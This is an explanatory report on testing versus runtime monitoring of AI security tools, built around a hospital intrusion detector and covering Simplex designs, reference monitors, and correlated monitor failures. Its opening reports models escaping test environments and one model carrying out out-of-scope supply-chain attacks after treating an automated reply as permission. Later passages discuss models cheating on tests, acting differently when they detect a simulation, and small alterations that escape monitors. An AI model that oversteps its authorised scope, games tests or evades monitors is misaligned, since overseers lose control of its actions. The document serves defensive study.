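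Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Test evidence therefore helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgement after the event, but the guardrails are a runtime control, not a test.

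AISI also found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI then measured this kind of behaviour in a simulation that touched no live systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a security test with a defined scope and observed whether it attacked software outside that scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other organisations build on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first,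 received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

OpenAI's tests ranked the two newer models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* and the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* compare the figures:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
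| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Followed harmful instructions from other agents (OpenAI) | 52% | 0% |

According to the forum post, the difference was smaller in simulated everyday programming work, where Astra was about half as likely as Sol to do things that users would strongly object to, and minor misbehaviour was almost equally common in both.

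### What such rates predict

The AISI result refutes the claim that Astra always stays within its instructions. The 29.2% attack rate does not carry over to deployment, because AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity and most real tasks look nothing like the test. If one task in 10,000 resembled the test and the safeguards did nothing, there would be about 29 attacks per million tasks. A large company might run a million tasks in a few weeks.

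A model that completes 50 runs without an attack could still have a true attack rate of almost 6% in that test, at 95% confidence. A low rate in one test also doesn't predict a low rate in another. Astra looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's figures but less safe in AISI's.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that treats its actions as real. It might attack more readily because nothing is at stake, or hold back because someone may be watching, so the result could be wrong in either direction. A frozen detector does not have this problem because it gives the same score to the same connection records whether or not they come from a test.

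Test scores can also be wrong because a model cheats. AISI checks for this by reading records of what the models it tests did, and believes it has caught every case of successful cheating in its published results. It also notes that more capable models may try harder to hide what they do.

### Tests by attackers go out of date

When nobody can prove that a system has a property, the remaining evidence comes from deliberately attacking it, and that evidence becomes less reliable as attackers improve. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.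 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A tester who used only Sol would have concluded that the network's defences held, and would have been wrong as soon as a better model became available. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

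We can conclude less about real companies from this result than the headlines suggest. The network was small, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Nobody was defending the network, and the Centre's deputy chief technology officer warned against concluding that a model could evade a capable security team. The test is therefore not evidence against monitoring. If anything, it shows that an attacker may need many hours to succeed, and 15 hours gives a defender time to notice.

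### Where evidence before deployment may be enough

The case for doing without monitoring is strongest for a frozen, narrow component with a property that can be specified exactly. Only a few components of a security product meet all three conditions.

| Component | What a vendor could establish in advance | Enough without monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Small frozen model that flags suspicious logins | Proof that it always flags more than 1,000 failed logins an hour | Yes, for that property |
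| Frozen model that sets how much traffic to record | Proof that the share never falls below a set minimum | Yes, for that property |
| Frozen model that sorts alerts, all of which analysts read promptly | Ordinary testing, and code that ensures no alert is lost | Usually, because a mistake does little harm |
| Frozen malware classifier | Accuracy on known files, resistance to known attacks | No, because attackers write new programs |
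| Intrusion detector that retrains monthly and can quarantine | Error rates on past traffic, perhaps a certified radius for part of it | No |
| Language model from another company that summarises logs | Test results, some checks on the training data | No, because nobody can rule out a backdoor or prompt injection |
| Agent that investigates alerts with its own tools | Rates of misbehaviour in simulations | No, because the rates vary with the test |

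A "yes" applies only to the stated property, not the whole component. The login model could satisfy its proof and still miss an intruder who guesses a password on the third attempt. The proof also covers only the model, so it doesn't protect against a bug in the program that counts failed logins, which would give the model the wrong number. The customer should also compare cryptographic fingerprints, which takes only a moment, to confirm that the installed model is the one the vendor verified.

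Requiring a component to be frozen does not prevent the vendor from updating it. If a program can verify a small model automatically, the vendor can retrain the model every month and release only versions that pass. Each new proof is as strong as the last, whereas a record of past successes comes from earlier versions of the model. No such proof is available for the intrusion detector as a whole, because nobody can formally specify its most important property, that it catches intruders.

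## How runtime monitoring and control are built

Nobody can prove in advance that the intrusion detector will catch intruders, so a hospital that uses it needs ways to notice when it goes wrong and to limit the damage. Taddeo and colleagues describe one of these in detail, a second copy of the system used as a baseline. Engineers in aviation and computer security developed most of the others, some of them decades earlier.

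### Comparing the detector with a clone

The clone in the 2019 proposal is a copy of the deployed system running in controlled conditions, not a simulation of it (a digital twin). The provider regularly attacks the clone in exercises that imitate real attacks and records how it behaves. If the deployed system diverges from this record by more than a set threshold, the provider gets an alert, whose severity increases with the divergence.

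The simplest way to measure divergence is to compare how often each copy raises an alarm. Suppose the clone flags 200 of 10,000 events on the vendor's test network (2.0%), while the hospital's detector flags 140 of 10,000 events on its own network (1.4%). If the events are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n events, is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

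The standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, so the 0.6-point gap is about 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 1,000. The hospital generates 10,000 decisions in five hours, so the vendor could notice the problem the same day.

The gap does not show what caused it. Somebody may have altered the deployed model, or the hospital's traffic may contain fewer suspicious events than the test network's. Alarms also tend to come in bursts, which makes a gap this size more likely to occur by chance. If the events came in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the gap would be only about 0.3 standard errors.

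A careful attacker would leave a much smaller gap. Suppose he alters the deployed model so that it suppresses one alarm in 10,000 events, the one about his own computer. The alarm rate falls from 2.00% to 1.99%, a difference of 0.05 standard errors. To detect it at three standard errors, the vendor would need about 35 million events from each copy. The hospital takes two years to generate that many, but the vendor replaces the model every month. Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that a skilful attack may cause a divergence too small to notice but large enough to succeed.

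The vendor can do much better by replaying the hospital's connection records on the clone, so that both copies process the same events. If the copies give different answers for even one event, the vendor knows which event to investigate. But the hospital then has to send the vendor all of those records. Replay also doesn't reveal drift, because two identical models give the same outdated answers.

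Neither comparison reveals a backdoor that was already in the model when the vendor copied it. Both copies give the trigger the same harmless score, and an attack exercise would expose the backdoor only if somebody included the trigger by chance. Adversarial inputs also cause the same errors in both copies.

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes a similar weakness in older security tools. These tools raise an alarm when a program departs from a model of its normal behaviour, which works if a virus has changed the program. But if a fault was there from the start and engineers derive the model from the program's code, the model includes the faulty behaviour as normal. Rushby suggests deriving the model from the program's behaviour during thorough tests instead, since testers would have fixed any fault they saw. Anything that never happened in the tests then raises an alarm. Applied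 to the detector, this method might catch a trigger, but it would also flag a lot of harmless behaviour that didn't occur in the tests. Rushby recommends logging such anomalies without raising an alarm when an untested situation is the more likely explanation.

A second detector from another vendor is less likely to contain the same backdoor as the first. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. The two detectors could still share weaknesses, as Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions did, especially if both vendors learned from the same poisoned public data. They would also disagree about much ordinary traffic.

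| Problem | Comparing alarm rates | Replaying events on the clone | Using another vendor's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model misses many attacks | Likely to reveal it | Reveals it | Likely to reveal it |
| Altered model suppresses one alarm in 10,000 | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it | Might, among many other disagreements |
| Hospital's traffic has changed | Often reveals it | Doesn't reveal it | Might reveal it |
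| Backdoor was there before copying | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it | Might reveal it |

### A threshold of 0%

Taddeo and colleagues warn that a threshold that is too sensitive could make monitoring unworkable, while one that is too high would make the system unreliable. They still suggest that a threshold of 0% might be practical for systems that meet their other two requirements, in-house development and adversarial training. They argue that small divergences in such systems should be rare and less likely to be false alarms.

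Whether this monitoring works depends mainly on how the vendor compares the two copies. If two uncompromised copies each flag an average of 2% of traffic, and each receives a separate sample of 10,000 items, they will flag exactly the same number only about 2% of the time. A 0% threshold, which allows no difference between the counts, would therefore raise an alert in about 98% of comparisons. In-house development and adversarial training cannot change this, because the differences come from sampling.

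When both copies process the same events, a 0% tolerance for disagreement makes sense for any frozen model, wherever the vendor developed it, because identical software should give identical answers. However, different hardware may round numbers differently and push a borderline score over the detection cutoff, so the vendor might ignore disagreements about scores almost exactly at the cutoff. Both copies also have to receive each monthly update at the same moment. A detector that kept learning from each customer's traffic would diverge from its clone even if nothing was wrong.

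Checking the installed model's cryptographic fingerprint would catch a replaced model file with far less computation than running the clone. But the clone can also expose tampering with the software around the model, such as the program that passes its scores to the network equipment.

### Drift and implausible inputs

Drift can make a system fail even if nobody attacks it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which at first succeeded in predicting flu outbreaks. Its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society, and Google withdrew the website after two years.

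A program detects drift by comparing recent data with a reference sample, usually from the testing period. It can compare the inputs without knowing whether the detector's decisions were right. For example, when the hospital's backups move to the cloud, large night-time transfers rise from 48 a day to 960, which stands out on the first night even if the usual number varies a lot.

A change in inputs shows that the old test results may no longer apply, but not that the detector has got worse. To find that out, someone has to check a sample of its decisions, which takes longer. The detector may also get worse without any visible change in its inputs if intruders change their methods but their traffic still looks ordinary.

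The choice of reference matters when an attacker introduces changes slowly. If a type of transfer becomes 1% more common every day, a program that compares each week with the last would probably miss the increase, which is only about 7%. After three months the transfer is about 2.4 times as common, so a comparison with a fixed reference would show the change. But legitimate changes also accumulate, so someone has to update the fixed reference periodically and check that the new one is free of attacks.

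The detector should probably keep running after a drift alarm. The hospital could require an analyst to approve quarantines based on the affected type of traffic, and the vendor could leave that traffic out of retraining until somebody has explained the change.

Input checks examine individual records. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues mention two common kinds in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A reasonableness check tests whether data lie within a plausible range, and a heartbeat check tests whether a component still sends its regular signal. The detector's input program could reject a connection record with a negative duration, or raise an alert if a network sensor sends nothing for a minute.

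A check can do harm if it treats an emergency as an error. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a severe upset when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, which the display software classified as implausible, triggering a reset. Rushby cites this as a case where the remedy was more dangerous than the fault. Attacks also produce unusual data, so the hospital should send implausible records to an analyst instead of discarding them. It could still prevent those records from triggering an automatic quarantine.

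Rushby's more general advice is to write down every assumption in the argument for a system's safety, then monitor those that a program can check. For the detector, one assumption might be that the sensors see all traffic between departments. Some assumptions can't be checked directly. In August 2005, a Boeing 777's navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Monitoring this assumption directly was not feasible, because it's often hard to tell that a component is faulty.

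### Switching to a simple fallback

A monitor that only raises alarms depends on someone reacting in time. In runtime assurance, the monitor can take control from the component it watches. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which did not need to identify the cause of the dive, then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

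Engineers call the usual design the Simplex architecture. Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and Lui Sha (2001) summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has four parts:

- a complex component that performs well but that nobody has fully verified;
- a monitor that checks whether the system is approaching a limit;
- a simple fallback that can keep the system within its limits;
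- a switch that transfers control to the fallback.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. If the brakes can slow the car by at most a, its highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is

v = √(2ad).

Before each action, a monitor should therefore check whether the fallback could still keep the car from crashing afterwards. If so, it lets the complex component act. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

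The same mistake is easy to make with quarantines. Suppose the detector can send ten requests a second and the network equipment takes three seconds to confirm each one. A monitor that counted only confirmed quarantines would let about 30 requests through before it counted the first. The monitor therefore has to count each request when approving it.

This design suits a detector that changes every month because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the complex component changes. The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it would still hold after a retraining that shifted every score. But the guarantee covers only the limits that the monitor enforces, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that people still need some confidence in the complex component.

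Aviation has standardised the approach. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. ASTM, a standards organisation, developed it mainly for unmanned aircraft and lists easier upgrades after certification among its benefits. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain two of its central rules as they stood in a late draft:

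- The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.
- In every situation in which the complex function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the whole system safe. Designers have to fill any gap or forbid operation in that situation.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the fallback proposes a recovery plan and the monitor simulates it before accepting it. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. This approach prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.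 It would be harder to apply to the detector, because a monitor can't predict what an intruder will do the way it can use the laws of motion to predict where an aircraft will be in five seconds.

Interest in the Simplex design has spread beyond aircraft. *GURU* applies it to groups of AI agents, with a rules engine as the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, because evidence from the design stage cannot guarantee that a learned component will encounter only situations its developers anticipated.

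### Limits, switch and fallback for the detector

A Simplex design for the detector could extend the small monitor that blocks quarantines of critical servers. With invented figures for a hospital with 2,000 computers, its rules might be:

| Limit | What the monitor checks | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine of critical servers or the equipment that connects them | Every request, before the network equipment receives it | Blocks the request and alerts an analyst |
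| At most five automatic quarantines in any hour | Requests approved in the last 60 minutes | Blocks the sixth and switches to the fallback |
| At most 20 computers in automatic quarantine at once | Requests approved, minus confirmed releases | Blocks the next and switches to the fallback |
| Detector is running the approved model | A signal every 30 seconds and the model's fingerprint | Switches after two missed signals or a wrong fingerprint |
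| Inputs are usable | Share of records that fail the input checks | Switches above 1% over ten minutes |

The first rule has to cover network equipment because the detector could otherwise take the laboratory server offline by quarantining the device that connects it. The hospital might also add exceptions, such as forbidding automatic quarantine of a computer in an operating theatre, just as the F-16's system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling.

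After a switch, the detector still scores traffic and sends alerts, but an analyst has to approve each quarantine. A few fixed rules still run automatically, such as one that cuts off any computer with more than 1,000 failed logins in an hour. These rules need their own limit and must respect the list of critical servers.

Under ASTM's coverage rule, this design has a gap if no analyst works at night, because nobody can approve quarantines and the fixed rules catch only crude attacks. The hospital would need to keep someone on call or accept in writing that its protection is weaker at those hours. Removing the limits at night would be worse, since nobody would be there to lift a wrongful quarantine.

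The hospital also has to decide when the detector can quarantine computers again. An unlatched switch restores control as soon as the condition that triggered it ends, while a latched switch also requires something else, such as a person's decision. A faulty detector with an unlatched switch could quarantine five computers an hour and reach the maximum of 20 in little more than three hours, whereas a latched switch would stop it at five until somebody had investigated. However, a latched switch also lets an attacker who provokes five quarantines disable automatic quarantine for longer, so the hospital might set separate limits for each department.

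Except during landing and refuelling, pulling up is almost always safer for an aircraft than hitting the ground. The detector has no fallback that is safe in every respect, because blocking a quarantine keeps a computer available to intruders as well as staff. The limits can also conflict. If the laboratory server is infected, one policy requires it to stay online and another requires it to be disconnected. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical threat first, even if it then breaks a less important limit. The hospital has to choose that order of priority in advance, because an analyst would have little time to do so during an attack.

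### The reference monitor

Security engineers had a similar idea much earlier, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to access something and allows only what the security policy permits. Its original source is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

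A reference monitor must be **always invoked**, meaning that every quarantine has to go through it. If the detector has its own password for the network equipment, it can bypass the monitor. Only the monitor should have that password, so that the detector can request a quarantine but cannot carry one out. The same applies to the vendor's remote support service and to any other product that can block computers. A program that reads a log of completed quarantines is not a reference monitor, because it runs too late to prevent them.

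**Tamper-proof.** The monitor should run separately from the detector, ideally on its own machine, and the detector should not be able to edit the list of critical servers. A malformed request from the detector could also exploit a bug in the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly require designers to protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data. In F3269, an "input manager" checks such data before the monitor uses it.

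A reference monitor must be small enough to verify. This one is, because it needs only a list, some counters, a clock and a few comparisons. If the vendor added a second learned model to judge whether each quarantine was sensible, the monitor might make better decisions, but nobody could verify it in the same way. Such a model could instead supply extra alerts from outside the reference monitor.

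Rushby explains that monitoring can guarantee only safety properties, which require that something bad does not happen. It cannot guarantee liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, because at any given moment the good thing could still happen later.

He illustrates this with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. "The pumps will eventually run" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", turns it into a safety property that a program can monitor.

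The hospital can use the same method to require that the detector score every connection within a minute. But the monitor can't check that the detector flags every intruder within an hour unless the monitor can recognise intruders itself. Chance and colleagues list deciding what is correct during operation as an unresolved problem in runtime verification.

### Privileges, logs and rollback

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs for its task. *Protection of Information*, a summary of security principles from Saltzer and Schroeder, lists it alongside the rule that access should be denied by default. The detector needs to read connection summaries and request quarantines, but not to read patients' files or connect freely to the internet. A language-model assistant that summarises alerts needs even less access. If it can read log entries but cannot request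 a quarantine, an attacker who uses prompt injection can make it write a misleading summary but not take a server offline.

Logs help people find out what went wrong and repair the damage. Shneiderman compares them to the flight recorders that have served civil aviation well. He notes that market managers could often repair the damage from sudden crashes caused by high-speed trading programs if they had adequate records of the trades. For each decision, the detector's log should contain the input, the model version, the score, the monitor's response and anything an analyst did afterwards. The detector should send these entries to a separate machine where it can add records but not change or delete them. Otherwise an intruder who took over the detector could erase the evidence.

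Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Rushby mentions recovering from software faults by restoring a saved state or restarting a component. For the detector, the vendor could reinstall last month's model, and the monitor could release every computer quarantined since the update. This works well after a faulty update, but it cannot bring back stolen data.

Poisoning makes rollback more difficult. If an attacker began adding malicious examples four months ago, last month's model is affected too. The vendor needs to keep several old versions, along with the training data for each, to find the last clean one. Going back that far also removes what the model has since learned about new attacks. An attacker who can trigger a rollback can restore a version he already knows how to evade. The monitor should therefore accept an older model only with an authorised person's approval.

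### Stopping the detector

Taddeo and colleagues consider the power to terminate a task the most important form of control, but it is easy to overlook. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that the user manual did not mention, and Shneiderman notes that the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. By contrast, F-16 pilots can turn off their collision-avoidance system, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this made them more willing to trust it.

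Switching off the detector's computer would leave the network equipment blocking the computers already in quarantine, so a better procedure has three steps. First, the network equipment stops accepting the monitor's password, which prevents new quarantines even if the detector and the monitor have both failed. An administrator then releases the computers that staff need, using a list stored elsewhere. Finally, analysts take over the search for intruders with their other tools.

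The hospital should practise this. Twice a year, staff could quarantine ten spare computers, stop the detector without using its own control panel, and measure how long it takes to reconnect all ten. They might find, for example, that the only copy of the instructions is on a server they cannot reach during an outage. Night-shift staff need to take part too, since they may have to act without help.

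### Delay, money and new ways in

An automatic check that looks up a computer in a list and updates a counter takes a fraction of a second. An analyst's approval takes much longer, and in 20 minutes an intruder with a 100-megabit connection can copy about 15 gigabytes. The hospital might therefore let the detector act first on ordinary office computers, where a wrongful quarantine does little harm, and require approval only for more important machines. False alarms add to the delay because analysts who see too many of them respond more slowly.

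The clone roughly doubles the computing needed for each customer whose traffic the vendor replays, and the attack exercises require skilled staff. The monitor is cheap to run, but engineering it is expensive because ASTM's approach requires it to meet the standard of assurance that the detector could not meet. Combining limits raises the cost further. Hobbs and colleagues report that an integrated system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft performs better than separate systems, but costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

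Each control also gives attackers a new target. The clone contains a working copy of the model, which a thief could use to test attacks in private. The log holds a detailed record of the hospital's traffic. An attacker could flood the input program with malformed records until more than 1% fail and the detector can no longer quarantine. The stop procedure would be the most valuable target, since it would let an attacker disable automatic quarantine with a single command. Requiring two people to approve a stop would make that harder, but it would also delay a lone night-shift administrator dealing with a wrongly quarantined server.

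## How to tell whether a monitor works

A hospital could install all of these controls without knowing whether they protect it. A year without alarms may mean that there was nothing to report or that the monitor missed everything. Evaluators therefore test a monitor on events for which they already know the right answer.

### What to measure

They need at least six measures, because a monitor can do well on one and badly on another:

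- detection rate, the share of problems for which the monitor raises an alarm;
- false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events for which it raises one;
- time to detection, from the start of the problem to the alarm;
- time to intervention, from the alarm until the harmful action stops;
- coverage, the share of possible kinds of harm for which the monitor has any check at all;
- loss averted, the share of the expected loss that the monitor prevents.

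For the detector, the problems are intrusions. For a monitor that watches the detector, they are the detector's own mistakes.

Loss averted matters most to the hospital, and it depends on most of the other measures. It roughly equals coverage × detection rate × the share of the loss still preventable when the intervention takes effect. With invented values of 90%, 95% and 90%, the monitor averts about 77% of the loss. In the earlier example, the monitor had to avert at least 70% to be worth using. If the detection rate fell to 80%, it would avert only about 65%, and the hospital would lose money.

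An average response time can hide long delays. A hospital that usually stops an attack within 20 minutes but takes six hours on Sunday nights should expect attackers to strike then. Across all industries, identifying and containing a breach takes far longer, 241 days according to an IBM figure cited in *CORTEX* (2025).

A monitor can also do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. Guerin (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measuring the safety gained, the remaining hazard and the loss of availability together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a vision model for landing aircraft that made errors on about 20% of images. Together, all the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error and reduced availability by about 0.3. One monitor reduced availability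 only a little on ordinary images but much more on corrupted ones. A hospital should likewise measure false alarms during network faults and software updates as well as during normal operation.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

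People often overlook this because they judge the detector by its error rates and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. If π is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

When intrusions are very rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines what share of alarms are real. Axelsson showed this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

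An evaluator can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the score at which the detector sounds an alarm, but the detector then misses more attacks. With invented figures for the million-event network, and five minutes to investigate each alarm, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Analyst time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
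| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% | 84 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 9 hours |
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 17 | 41% | 1.4 hours |

One analyst can investigate 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift. If she picks them at random, she will find about one of the ten malicious events at the low threshold, eight at the medium one and seven at the high one. The low threshold is therefore the worst for her, although it is the most sensitive and looks best in a laboratory test. If the detector ranks alarms well, she can start with the highest scores and will miss fewer malicious events at the low threshold.

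The calculation also assumes that she investigates the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half of its alarms were false.

A monitor that checks the detector has the same problem. If the detector makes 48,000 decisions a day and five are wrong, a monitor that catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions will raise about 480 false alarms a day and four or five true ones. Fixed limits, such as the ban on quarantining critical servers, avoid this because they don't depend on an estimate of whether a decision was right.

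### When both checks miss the same attack

Suppose the detector misses 1% of attacks and a second program that looks for the same attacks misses 5%. Multiplying these rates gives the share that gets past both only if the failures are independent, in which case it is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the second program misses every attack that the detector misses, 1% get past both, 20 times as many.

Failures are seldom independent, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Imagine that 10% of attacks are slow and stealthy. The detector misses 10% of these, the second program misses half of them, and neither misses anything else. Their overall miss rates are still 1% and 5%, but 0.5% of attacks get past both (10% × 10% × 50%). In general,

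P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the two programs tend to have difficulty with the same attacks.

A monitor that shares origins with the system it checks can miss the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems can have in common, including training data, a base model, a training procedure and the tools around the model. Buying the monitor from a different vendor removes only some of these, since vendors often train on the same public data.

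Different vendors' models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for agreement by chance. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking each other than their individual scores suggest.

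In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI in place of student programmers. They had five coding agents, using 23 models, write the same program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 versions passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

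Redundancy still helped. Taking a majority vote of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Dependence is therefore no reason to drop a second check, but it is a reason to measure how much the check helps. Random inputs are also an easier test than an attacker, who would look for the cases in which the versions fail together.

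Ghanem proposes a way to measure the overlap, the coincident-failure ratio. Adapted to the detector, it is

ρ = (second program's miss rate on attacks the detector missed) / (its miss rate on a separate sample of attacks).

A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. In the example with stealthy attacks, the ratio is 50% / 5%, or 10. The evaluator needs a large set of attacks to estimate the ratio. If she runs 10,000, the detector will miss about 100. If the second program misses 50 of those, its true miss rate on such attacks is probably between 40% and 60%, so the ratio is roughly between 8 and 12.

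Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio for each type of flaw and measuring again whenever either model changes, which for this detector means every month. The test attacks should stay secret, since an attacker who knew them could prepare different ones. Ghanem has not tried the procedure in an experiment, and no test set includes attacks that nobody has thought of.

### How well people oversee machines

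The last check is often a person, whose mistakes can also depend on the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the aid did not flag.

The most relevant experiment tested security analysts who sort suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it. Bono altered some verdicts so that each queue included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

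When the agent wrongly called the malicious email safe, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without AI. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of analysts made the same mistake, compared with 48% without AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. Analysts seem to have checked the agent's answer when it called an email malicious, but not when it called one safe.

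A human check can lose its independence when analysts see the agent's verdict. In the experiment, the agent missed 20% of malicious emails. If analysts had missed those emails at the control group's rate of 17%, 3.4% of all malicious emails would have got past both the agent and the analysts. When the verdict was on the screen, 9.2% got past both.

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent clears, and Microsoft's product already closes such emails itself. But at the experiment's rates, 1,000 cleared emails would include 50 malicious ones, and analysts who reviewed them all would catch about 27. The review would also take up analysts' time, and they would wrongly flag about 133 legitimate emails. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm one successful phishing email does, which the experiment did not measure. Microsoft was also testing its own product,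 and a queue of 25 emails can't show how analysts behave after months with the agent.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and repaired just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An evaluator therefore learns little by asking overseers how confident they are.

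A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from six people. Experience seemed to help: advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although these groups were also small.

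In three experiments reported in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Other members of the team caught many of the rest. The person still made useful discoveries, such as noticing that measurements stayed on a 0.05 mm grid when the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm.

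### Why some studies find much less bias

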